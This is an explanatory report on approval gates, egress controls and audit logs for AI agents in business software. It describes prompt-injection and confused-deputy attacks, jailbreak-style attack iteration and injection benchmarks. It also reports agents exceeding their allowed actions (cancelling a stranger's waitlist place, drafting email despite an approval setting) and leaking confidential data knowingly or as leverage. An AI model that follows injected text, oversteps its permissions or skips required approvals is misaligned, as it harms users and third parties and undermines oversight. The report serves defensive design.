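# Tool-call confirmation, egress controls and audit logging for AI agents in business software

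## How agents act on business data and how they go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. In a company, these tools include email, the customer database, the contract archive and the accounting system. An agent with access to them can sort support tickets, update records, match invoices to payments and answer routine letters. It can also send a confidential file to the wrong person or delete a record that nobody meant it to touch.

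Companies commonly put three safeguards around such agents. An approval gate holds an action until a person allows or refuses it. Egress control limits which recipients, addresses and services the agent can send data to. An audit log is a protected record of each action, including who or what took it, when, on what data and by whose authority. In the Australian Signals Directorate's 2026 guide *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six government cyber agencies from five countries recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that reads invoices and contracts is already outside that advice, so companies that use one depend heavily on how well these safeguards work.

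### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop between a language model and the software around it. The software assembles a block of text containing the company's standing instructions, the user's request, a description of each available tool and any data the agent has fetched so far. The model reads this text and proposes a tool call, which is a structured request to run one operation with specific arguments, such as sending an email to a particular address with a particular attachment. The software runs the call and adds the result (for example, a list of invoices, the text of a letter or an error message) to the block. The model then reads the updated block, and the loop repeats until it produces a final answer instead of another tool call.

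So the model never accesses the mail server directly. Every email and record change first passes through ordinary software, where a company can set rules that apply whatever text the model produces. These rules are called enforced controls. The loop also creates a risk, because once the agent fetches a stranger's message, that message sits in the same block of text as the company's own instructions.

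*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing text that reads like an instruction. It follows the text and copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, then proposes to email that file to the auditor. The company permits the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, yet the email would send the auditor the raw invoice rows, which the user had ruled out.

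Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which can be detected only by relating the call to earlier steps, in this case through a record of what went into the file. A local violation, such as addressing a file to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the proposed call and its arguments. In their threat model, the attacker controls text that the agent encounters but can't alter the user's restriction or the software that records events and lets calls through. The attack succeeds only if a forbidden action runs, so the distinction between proposing an action and running it is important.

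### Whose authority the agent uses

The software that runs a tool call needs an account to run it under. Microsoft, whose Entra service manages company accounts, offers two arrangements. In the attended arrangement, the user signs in and the application passes the user's token (a digital pass that proves who signed in and what they may do) to the agent service. The service exchanges it for a token that carries the agent's identity and the permissions the user has delegated, so the agent can reach only what the user may reach and has consented to. In the unattended arrangement, the agent signs in with its own credentials and uses rights the company has given it directly. Microsoft suggests this for scheduled tasks, monitoring and sending mail from the agent's own mailbox.

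An agent can run under a user's account or its own, and neither is plainly safer. An invoice agent that runs under the finance manager's account can read whatever the manager has delegated, which may well be most of the ledger, and can message anyone the manager can. Its own account could be much narrower, with read access to one folder and permission to email one address. But then anyone who can give the agent a task, or insert text into what it reads, gets some use of that account's rights, even if they have no such rights themselves.

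The standard remedy is least privilege, which gives each account only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies define this as the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed, with credentials that expire when the task is done. They also want software to check permissions at every call, because if it checks only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. They give everyday examples of excessive access, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings or an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

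Least privilege limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't solve the invoice case. The agent needs to read the raw rows to compute the totals, and it needs to email the auditor to complete the task. Even with only those permissions, it can still send report.csv.

### Hostile text

The vendor's note is an example of prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as instructions. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) distinguishes this from jailbreaking, in which a user attacks the model directly to make it produce something its developer has forbidden. Willison, a software developer who helped coin the term "prompt injection" in 2022, worries that people who confuse the two will dismiss prompt injection, since a jailbreak mostly embarrasses the model's developer. In a prompt injection, a third party writes the text and the user loses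 data.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the weakness to how language models work. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. For example, a job applicant can hide an instruction in a CV to approve the applicant, and a recruiter's system that should only score the CV may obey it.

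In SQL injection, which looks like a similar problem, an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary field on a web page. Engineers fixed it with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database can never run the input as a command. David C thinks it very possible that language models will never get an equivalent fix. Detectors, special training and markers around outside text all try to add a separation between commands and data that the technology itself lacks. Attacks could still become rare without a guaranteed fix. In one test that Willison (2026) relays, the newest models, with other defences around them, resisted every attempt. But a company that relies on this resistance is relying on a learned tendency, which could fail.

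### Mistakes and shortcuts

Agents can cause harm without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a case that ABC News had reported the day before. In April a man in Melbourne had asked an agent to book him into an often overbooked pilates class. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. It found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed, and did so. It also cancelled the place of the person at the top of a waiting list, which moved its user from fourth to third.

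The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* describes a flaw in the gym's software. The software checked that requests to make a reservation or join a waiting list came from the right account, but it didn't check cancellations, so the agent was able to remove a stranger from the list. When the user told the agent to put the stranger back, the software correctly refused to let it sign up another person, and the stranger could only rejoin at the back.

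The Australian Signals Directorate treats this as specification gaming, meaning that the agent technically achieved the objective but in a way that conflicted with the user's intent. The Next Web cites the security researcher Florian Roth, who considered the user partly responsible because he had asked to jump the queue when no legitimate feature allowed it. Accounts differ on the order of events. *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class* (Tidy, 2026) puts the request before the cancellation, while The Next Web takes ABC News to mean that the agent had already cancelled the booking as a test. The ABC News passage quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) could support either reading. All of this rests largely on the user's own account, and he has since deleted his blog post and declined a BBC interview.

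The order makes little difference to the design of safeguards, because in both versions the cancellation, the one step that nobody could reverse, ran without anyone approving it. Yet when the user later asked the agent to report the flaw to the software provider, it drafted the email and waited for his approval before sending it.

Agents can also leak data when they take shortcuts. *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a Vals AI experiment in which personal assistants pursued a refund after the 28-day claim deadline had passed. One of them disclosed a private family illness to five companies as leverage. Filters for hostile text are not designed to prevent this kind of disclosure.

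### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that somebody with fewer privileges uses for their own ends. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a procurement agent. A company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. This sets off no alerts, and the audit log looks legitimate because every entry shows a trusted agent doing things it had permission to do.

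An employee may also misuse an agent. In another of the agencies' scenarios, someone outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has broad write access.

Krebs on Security (2026) describes a January 2026 attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant. The attacker put an instruction into the title of an issue report, then used several further flaws to get a malicious package into Cline's nightly release, which developers received as an official update. The developers had authorised Cline to act for them, and that authority passed to a separate agent they had never evaluated.

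Prompt injection and the confused deputy problem often occur together. In the invoice example, the vendor has no right to open the company's ledger or write to its auditor, but does both through the agent. David C therefore proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but they can only reduce how likely a language model is to be confused and how much damage results. The article also cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

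Applied strictly, the rule would stop the invoice attack. After reading the vendor's note, the agent would have only a vendor's rights, so it couldn't open the ledger or write to the auditor. It also couldn't finish the reconciliation, so a company would probably have to split the job between one agent that reads vendors' documents and another that handles the ledger and email, and strictly limit what passes between them.

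### The lethal trifecta

The best-known description of the data-theft version of this problem is Willison's "lethal trifecta", from June 2025. It is the combination of three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could be used to send data out. Each is ordinary, and reading private data is often the reason for having the agent. Together they let an outsider plant an instruction that makes the agent collect private data and send it to them. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the agent then has no private data to steal, doesn't read the planted instruction, or can't send the data out.

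An agent can send data out through an inconspicuous channel, such as a request to a web address, an image that loads or a link for the user to click. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found the trifecta, and notes that vendors almost always responded by blocking the outbound channel, which left the model as susceptible to injected text as before. In 2026, Willison still held that this channel is by far the easiest of the three parts to restrict without making the product much less useful. Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI brought to ChatGPT in June 2026, takes this approach. It limits outbound requests but is not guaranteed to keep injected text from affecting an answer. However, a vendor's fix protects only that vendor's own combination of tools, and users who connect tools from several sources can recreate the trifecta without noticing.

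The three capabilities are an excellent checklist for theft, but they don't cover everything an agent can do wrong. The harm at the gym was a cancellation, which didn't require leaking any secrets. The invoice agent has all three capabilities, but it sends data out by emailing the auditor, and a company can't block that email without also stopping the agent from doing its task.

### Where the safeguards act

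| Safeguard | Point on the loop | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | After the model proposes a call, before the software runs it | Prevents it, if the reviewer refuses |
| Egress control | When the software runs a call that sends something out | Limits it to permitted destinations |
| Audit log | Alongside every step, with the outcome added once the call has run | Reveals it |

An approval gate can stop any kind of call, including deletions and payments that send no data anywhere, but it depends on a person noticing that something is wrong. Egress control works without human attention, so it blocks a transfer to an unlisted address even when the model has followed hostile text and the reviewer has clicked "approve". It doesn't restrict what the agent does to records inside the company or what it sends to listed addresses. A log doesn't stop anything by itself, but it can help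 shorten an attack if somebody is watching it. As David C points out, attackers usually have to refine their attempts, and a run of failed tool calls may reveal them early.

In their simplest forms, tool-call confirmation and egress controls would not stop report.csv from being sent. A reviewer who sees only the email tool and the auditor's name in the approval prompt has no reason to refuse, and the auditor is on the list of permitted recipients. The audit log would record both the copying of the rows and the sending of the file, so an investigator could connect them, but only after the auditor had the rows. In the gym case, requiring confirmation for cancellations would have given the user a chance to refuse before the stranger lost their place. Egress controls would not have helped, because the agent was communicating with the booking system it was supposed to use.

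## How well agents resist hostile text and keep secrets unaided

The more often an agent proposes harmful calls, the more the three safeguards matter. An agent may propose one because it has followed hostile text or misjudged what it may disclose. By late 2026, the most resistant models followed hostile text in only a few per cent of test cases. Agents do much worse in tests of secrecy, even when nobody is attacking them.

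### Attacks hidden in office tasks

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is a benchmark of prompt injection in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It covers very recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. PromptArmor, which sells AI security products, took the tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks modelled on professional work. A software pipeline added hostile text based on attacks that PromptArmor's researchers had found in the real world. The attacker might aim to steal data, install ransomware (software that locks files until the owner pays) or manipulate a system without authorisation.

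PromptArmor calls its method of verifying success deterministic. In a benchmark like this, that normally means a program checks for a specific harmful outcome, such as data arriving at the attacker's address, so no second model judges whether the agent misbehaved. Such a check gives the same answer every time, but it can miss harm its designers didn't anticipate.

These are the shares of test cases in which the attack succeeded:

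| Developer | Newer models | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon 2.4%, Gemini 4 Argon 4.3% | Gemini 3.6 Flash 22.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra 7.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol 33.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 10.0% | Claude Opus 5 10.0% |
| Meta | Muse Wonder 15.2% | Muse Spark 1.1 38.6% |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Small 30.0% | Inkling 39.0% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max 30.5% | Qwen3.7-Max 36.2% |
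| xAI | Grok 4.7 33.3% | Grok 4.5 91.4% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 37.1% | GLM-5.2 39.0% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro 50.0% | Kimi K3 31.4% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 51.4% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 49.5% |
| Reflection | Beam 1.0 72.9% | |

Across the 21 models that PromptArmor tested first (all those in the table except Gemini 4 Carbon), attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases. The order of the top models is fairly uncertain. GPT-6 Astra's rate has a 95% margin of error of 3.8 percentage points either way, so its range overlaps with those of both Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2. Every percentage in the table fits a denominator of 210, so Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% probably represents five successful attacks. All the models ran at medium reasoning effort, and the rates could differ at other settings.

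PromptArmor also looked for attacks that still work, arguing that existing benchmarks rely on outdated methods that fail against the strongest models. It advertises leading success rates against every provider. The results are therefore a better guide to what a well-informed attacker can achieve than to how often an agent would go wrong in a week of ordinary mail. PromptArmor sells protection, so it has an interest in high numbers, and its choice of attacks could raise the overall level. That interest less easily explains the nearly fortyfold gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Grok 4.5.

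### The developers' own figures

Developers report their own tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model roughly matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but that it is in some respect more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them.

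Anthropic's card of 5 February 2026 is more detailed, breaking down attack success rates by kind of agent, number of attempts and whether extra safeguards were on, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. In one configuration, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without the extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without them and 57.1% with them.

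OpenAI and Google have been less specific. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, now an old model, gave scores on named injection tests but didn't separate success rates by kind of agent. Google's launch materials for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance without giving a number, according to a later comparison by VentureBeat. The adversarial robustness section of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers jailbreaks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The attacker in those cases is the user, so a company can't use the results to predict how the model would treat a hostile note from a vendor.

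Even when two developers publish results, a buyer often can't compare them. VentureBeat contrasts a score for robustness against known attacks on one kind of agent with a success rate per attempt across 129 browser environments, where the attacker adapted in real time. The second test is much harder, so a model could look worse only because its developer chose to run that test. FrontierBreach gives every model the same test, which is probably its main value to a company choosing between models.

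### Why a low rate can still matter

Gray Swan ran a three-week contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, including email assistants, shopping bots and coding agents. They succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an attacker who can send an agent one email can usually send another. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the contest probably understates how often the agents did something harmful.

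A rate of 0.5% sounds reassuring until the attempts add up. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.995^200). One success may be enough for theft, because the company can't recall a customer list after it has been sent out.

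Real attempts are not independent, however, so the formula can be far off. In Anthropic's February figures, the success rate was 17.8% per attempt. If attempts were independent, the cumulative rate would reach 79% by the eighth try, but the attacker needed about 200 tries to reach that level. This is probably because an average rate combines easy targets with very hard ones. The easy targets are compromised within a few attempts, and many of the rest may withstand hundreds more.

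Suppose an agent handles ten kinds of task. In one kind, each attack has a 5% chance of success, and in the other nine, attacks never work. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but an attacker who picks one kind at random and tries 200 times has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, because attacks never work on nine of the ten kinds. An attacker who knows which kind is weak will almost certainly succeed in 200 tries.

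Attackers also learn from failed attempts, which pushes the risk back up. One automated method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, generates candidate texts, tries them on the target model, discards the weak ones and develops the promising ones until something works. According to SecurityWeek, it requires no knowledge of the model's internals. An attacker can do this privately on the same commercial model that a company uses, then send the company only the text that worked. The company would see one attempt, which could be far more likely to succeed than the average attempt in any benchmark. Many companies use the same few models, so a text that works against one company may well work against others.

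Repeated attempts against the live system may also show up in the log. The formula is most useful as a warning about multiplying small probabilities. To estimate its actual risk, a company would need to know which of its tasks are vulnerable and who can reach them, and a single published rate doesn't include that information.

### Filters and attacks on the open web

A company can use a filter to detect injected text before the agent's model reads it. McKerchar reports in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that attackers who adapt their text to such defences consistently get past them.

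Outside the laboratory, the attacks are less advanced. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, describes an April 2026 study in which Google searched Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, for prompt injections. Google found harmless pranks, attempts to manipulate search rankings and attempts to steal data. Malicious attempts rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

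That is quick growth for three months, but the percentage covers only attempts, not how many worked or how likely an agent is to encounter one. A public web archive also contains no private email or vendor invoices, which many business agents spend their time reading. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the risk to an invoice agent, though it strongly suggests that people are now planting hostile text for agents to find. McKerchar considers the threat still mostly theoretical because the best-known cases are researchers' demonstrations and no large company has yet suffered a widely understood disaster.

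### The case for better models

Models have become much harder to attack. SecurityWeek describes 2025 tests by Google DeepMind in which Tree of Attacks with Pruning succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario, and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which was still far too often to rely on the model alone. On FrontierBreach, the attack success rate for GPT-6 Astra is less than a quarter of that for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rate fell from 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7. Rates from the two tests aren't directly comparable, but newer models did better in both.

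A more resistant model leaves fewer harmful calls for other safeguards to catch. If the FrontierBreach rates applied to a company's own mail, 1,000 attacks would lead GPT-5.6 Sol to take the attacker's side about 333 times and GPT-6 Astra about 76 times. An approval gate that missed one harmful call in ten would let through about 33 from Sol and 8 from Astra, assuming it caught both models' calls equally well. The same applies to automated reviewers, second models that check an agent's calls. A company can get this benefit by changing one setting, with no new work for its staff.

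Better models also help where simple external controls can't. In the invoice example, a model that ignored the vendor's note would have sent the auditor only the summary totals. External controls could ensure the same result only by enforcing data-flow rules, which take considerably more effort to set up than simple controls do.

Newer models do not always resist attacks better, however. Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse on FrontierBreach than Kimi K3, at 50.0% against 31.4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 did no better than Claude Opus 5. A company that upgrades for better coding or lower prices could get an agent that is easier to attack, so it should test resistance separately each time it changes models. Even 2.4% is a high failure rate for the only control between a stranger's email and the company's ledger.

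### Leaks without an attacker

An agent that resists hostile text can still leak data while following its instructions. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) describes a November test by Cyberhaven, a data security company. The researchers built a simulated marketing department and told agents to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. The agents could read the relevant internal documents, including confidential board materials and customer data, and the test made clear which documents were confidential. Business Quarter's account mentions no attacker or hostile text.

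Confidential information became public in 87 of 100 runs. Three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) leaked information in 57 of 60 runs and published entire confidential files in 16 of them. The other two models leaked information in 30 of 40 runs. Agents often recognised during the task that the information was confidential but published it anyway. In many leaks, the agent took facts from a sensitive document and put them into the new report, so a control that only stopped the original files from leaving would have missed them.

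The researchers programmed the simulated user to answer any request for permission by telling the agent to use its own judgement. That reply could have influenced at most 33 of the 87 leaks, because in the other 54 the agent published before the user had replied. In 69 of the leaking runs, the agent never raised the relevant material with the user before it became public. These agents decided for themselves whether to ask, what to mention and whether to wait for the answer. An approval gate takes away at least the last of those decisions.

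The finding that leaks occurred seems solid. People reviewed 29 of the automatically classified runs, confirmed a leak in every one, and agreed with the classification in 26. The 87% rate is much less general because it comes from one simulated company and one task, which was to publish something with confidential sources close at hand. An agent that updates customer records and can't publish would have a very different rate. Cyberhaven also has a commercial interest in the result, since it launched a product for securing agents' data on 5 November (Cyberhaven, 2026). The test didn't include that product, so the results are no evidence that it works.

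Agents have also leaked company data in real work. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, reports that AI coding agents put more than 13,000 screenshots in public code repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a research benchmark with no security product behind it, supports the same conclusion. It tested office agents for contextual integrity, the principle that information should go only where the norms of its original setting allow. LeadDev, a publication for software engineering managers, reports that the agents broke these norms in 16% to 51% of cases, depending on the model. One agent, asked to negotiate a software renewal, correctly gave the vendor usage figures and competitors' benchmarks, but also disclosed the company's negotiating tactics, its contingency budget and a planned acquisition.

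Those rates are well below Cyberhaven's, probably because the tasks differ, but they are higher than the best injection results. Better models may not lower them. LeadDev reports that agents with higher task completion rates often committed more privacy violations, and that additional computing power made the problem worse. An agent that gathers and uses more material will often write a more persuasive letter, but it also has more secrets it could include.

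## Choosing which tool calls wait for a person

If a company held every tool call for approval, someone would have to review the agent's calls all day. Account permissions don't show which calls need approval. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) distinguishes between having a valid credential and authority for a specific action. For example, the invoice agent's account can email the auditor, but its user authorised only an email with the summary totals. So a company has to choose in advance which calls run immediately, which wait for a person and which the agent can't make.

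### Sorting calls by their consequences

Whether a tool call should wait for a person depends on how much damage it could do, whether it can be undone, how sensitive its data is and who would receive that data. These factors can change with the setting. For example, staff can restore a deleted file if the folder keeps old versions, but not if it has no backup. Sharing a spreadsheet of invoices is routine within the finance team but would be a leak outside it.

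Ou (2026), in *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight*, describes three tiers that many companies now use. Calls that only read data run without approval. Reversible changes also run, with fuller logging and a check afterwards. Irreversible actions, payments and calls involving personal data wait for a person, and sometimes for more than one. For the invoice agent, a reasonable version would be:

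| Tool call | Harm if wrong | Can staff undo it? | Data and audience | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice or ledger | Low by itself | Nothing to undo | Sensitive, agent only | Run |
| Draft an email or report | Low | Yes, until someone sends it | Sensitive, agent and user | Run |
| Send inside the company | Moderate | Partly | Colleagues, some without access to the ledger | Run if every recipient may already see the data, otherwise hold |
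| Send outside the company | High | No | Outsiders | Hold, and show the reviewer the attachment |
| Make a payment | High | Sometimes, with the bank's help | Bank and payee | Hold, with a second approver for large sums |
| Delete a record | High | Only from a backup | Company records | Hold, or remove the tool |

To assign a tier from this table, the software needs more than the tool's name. The same email tool sends both internal and external messages, so the software also has to check the recipient and the attachment. Earlier steps matter too. Reading a vendor's note doesn't change the ledger, but it makes every later call more suspect, so a company could reasonably hold more calls once the agent has read outside text.

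Tools often come labelled as read-only or destructive. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, these labels are only hints. Ou notes a warning in the specification against using them for security decisions, because nobody can verify the descriptions an untrusted supplier writes. A company that relies on these labels could let a mislabelled deletion through as a harmless read, so companies should assign the tiers themselves.

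### What the cyber agencies advise

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies issued joint guidance saying that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which tool calls wait for a person. An agent that has followed hostile text can't be relied on to report itself, and the agents in Cyberhaven's test usually didn't ask a person first even without an attacker.

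The agencies advise operators to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require approval where an error would have serious consequences. Their examples are system resets, network egress and the deletion of critical records. They also advise quarantining any request to delete logs until a person approves it. An uncertain agent should, by default, stop and refer the matter to a person.

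The agencies list network egress as an example of a costly error, which leaves room to exempt routine requests to known addresses. A literal reading, with approval required for all egress, would be unworkable for an agent that loads hundreds of web pages a day. The guidance contains no thresholds, so an operator still has to decide which errors are costly enough to require approval.

For moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, and for high stakes they add a person. The value of several agents depends on how different they are. Three copies of one model that all read the same vendor's note could make the same mistake, so their agreement would add very little assurance.

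### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies to a whole session instead of a single call. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

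"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a record or a bank balance. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, through human approval or another reliable means of validation. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C is broader than the trifecta's third part, so the rule also covers a vendor's note that makes an agent delete a record or pay a false invoice, even if no data leaves the company.

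The invoice agent has all three. Meta's example of an email assistant shows ways to remove or restrict one. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, or work in a test environment without real data, which removes B. To restrict C, it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

The last two options differ more than Meta's example suggests. An invoice agent limited to trusted recipients would satisfy the rule but could still send report.csv to the auditor, who is a trusted recipient. The limit stops an attacker from receiving the data, but a person or an automated check still has to review the contents to stop the wrong data from going to a trusted recipient.

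Meta presents the rule as protection against the worst effects of prompt injection and warns that it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. A company could follow it perfectly and still have an accident like the gym cancellation. Meta also acknowledges that a design can fail when a user confirms a warning without thinking. The rule is a good test of whether an agent needs a gate, and the tiers determine which of its calls the gate should hold.

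### When a prompt is worth its cost

If a tool call has probability p of being harmful, and a harmful call causes a loss L, the expected loss from running the call without review is p·L.

If a person reviews it, the company pays the cost of the review, c, every time. The reviewer catches a harmful call with probability d, so the expected loss from harmful calls falls to p·(1 − d)·L. But the reviewer also refuses a good call with probability r, and each wrong refusal costs v. A call is good with probability 1 − p, so wrong refusals add (1 − p)·r·v. Asking is cheaper when

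c + p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·r·v < p·L,

which simplifies to

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·r·v.

The left side is the loss that the review prevents, and the right side is what the review costs. With p = 0.001, d = 0.45, c = $0.27, r = 0.083 and v = $20, the right side is $1.93. The values of d and r come from a study, described later, of how well people catch harmful requests. The value of p and the dollar amounts are illustrative. For a call that could lose the company $50,000, the left side is $22.50, so the review is worth its cost. For a call that could lose $1,000, the left side is $0.45, and the company would do better to let the call run. The break-even loss is about $4,300.

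The reviewer's time accounts for only $0.27 of that $1.93. The other $1.66 is the cost of good calls that the reviewer wrongly refuses. In this example, a clearer prompt that halved wrong refusals would lower the break-even loss to about $2,400, while making the reviewer's time free would lower it only to about $3,700.

The answer is also sensitive to p. With the other values unchanged, asking a person about the $1,000 call becomes worthwhile when p exceeds about 0.43%. If the agent followed one attack in ten, as Claude Fable 5.2 did on FrontierBreach, p would reach that level if about one task in 23 contained an attack aimed at that call. A $1,000 payment might therefore deserve review when the agent has just read a vendor's email, but not when it has read only the company's own records.

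The formula treats d as fixed, but d probably falls as people see more prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At d = 0.05, the break-even loss in the example rises to almost $39,000. Each prompt about a call that could cause a small loss can make the reviewer worse at catching one that could cause a large loss, so a company that applies the formula to each call separately will ask for confirmation too often.

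L is easy to estimate for a payment but hard for a leaked contract. Expected loss is also the wrong measure for a loss that would ruin the company. A company that couldn't survive losing $5 million shouldn't treat a one-in-a-million chance of that loss as a $5 expense.

### Confirming steps to save time

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, also used a formula to decide when an agent should ask, but their aim was to minimise the time a user needs to get a long task done correctly. In their first study, they watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, including booking travel and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, participants usually went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited for it to redo the rest.

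The researchers built their model on this pattern. Each step has a probability of success, and once one step fails, every later step counts as wrong. The model adds up the expected time for checking, finding the error and redoing the work, then works backwards from the last step to find the pause points that keep this total lowest. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only about 60% of the time, so a check partway through can prevent a lot of wasted work.

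Zhou and colleagues then tested the method with 48 people on simulated shopping, image editing and a cooking game. It cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 participants preferred it. The advantage could be smaller with current agents, because the study assumed agents that often failed, and the best schedule has fewer pauses as steps become more reliable.

The model used by Zhou and colleagues has no term for irreversible losses. It would count a payment to the wrong supplier only as the time needed to diagnose, correct and repeat the step, as if the money came back. Ou describes the study as evidence for asking at the point where actions become irreversible, but Zhou and colleagues placed their checks based on expected time. The decision formula does include the loss, but it covers only one call at a time, so it leaves out the benefit of catching an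 early error before later steps build on it.

The two methods suit different parts of a task. While the invoice agent is matching rows and drafting a summary, the user can check its work on a time-saving schedule. The email to the auditor should require its own confirmation, regardless of the schedule.

### What products let users decide

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions, nearly all from research papers. It assesses them on three qualities: little work for the user, rules with a formal basis, and deterministic enforcement, meaning the same call always gets the same answer. Twelve systems reduced the user's work, eleven had formally grounded rules, and twelve had deterministic enforcement. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

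The researchers also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT in chat mode and in agent mode, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These products tended either to interrupt the user often or to give them little control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which operated a remote browser, had no permission settings and used Gmail without asking.

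Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when the "Needs approval" setting was on. In the browser's log, the request was marked as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

An unsent draft does little harm, and under the table above it could be created without a person's approval. But the user had chosen a person as the reviewer and got a model instead, without being told. The cyber agencies advise against this delegation, and a company that relied on the setting would have misunderstood its own safeguards. The only stricter option was to block the tool.

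Anthropic now openly uses a model to approve tool calls by default. Auto mode, in which an automated reviewer checks calls in place of the user, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would get the same default on those plans the next week, and that administrators of Enterprise accounts would get an email before their default changed. This openness answers part of the complaint about secrecy. However, the announcement doesn't mention the "Needs approval" setting, so a company that depends on it should test it with a harmless draft. In Claude Code, administrators can fix the default mode or turn auto mode off.

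Codex already had a separate setting for its automated reviewer, which was off by default when Michael and Roesner tried it. Users could turn it on or off for a whole session but not for individual tools. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer around the end of July.

### Automated reviewers

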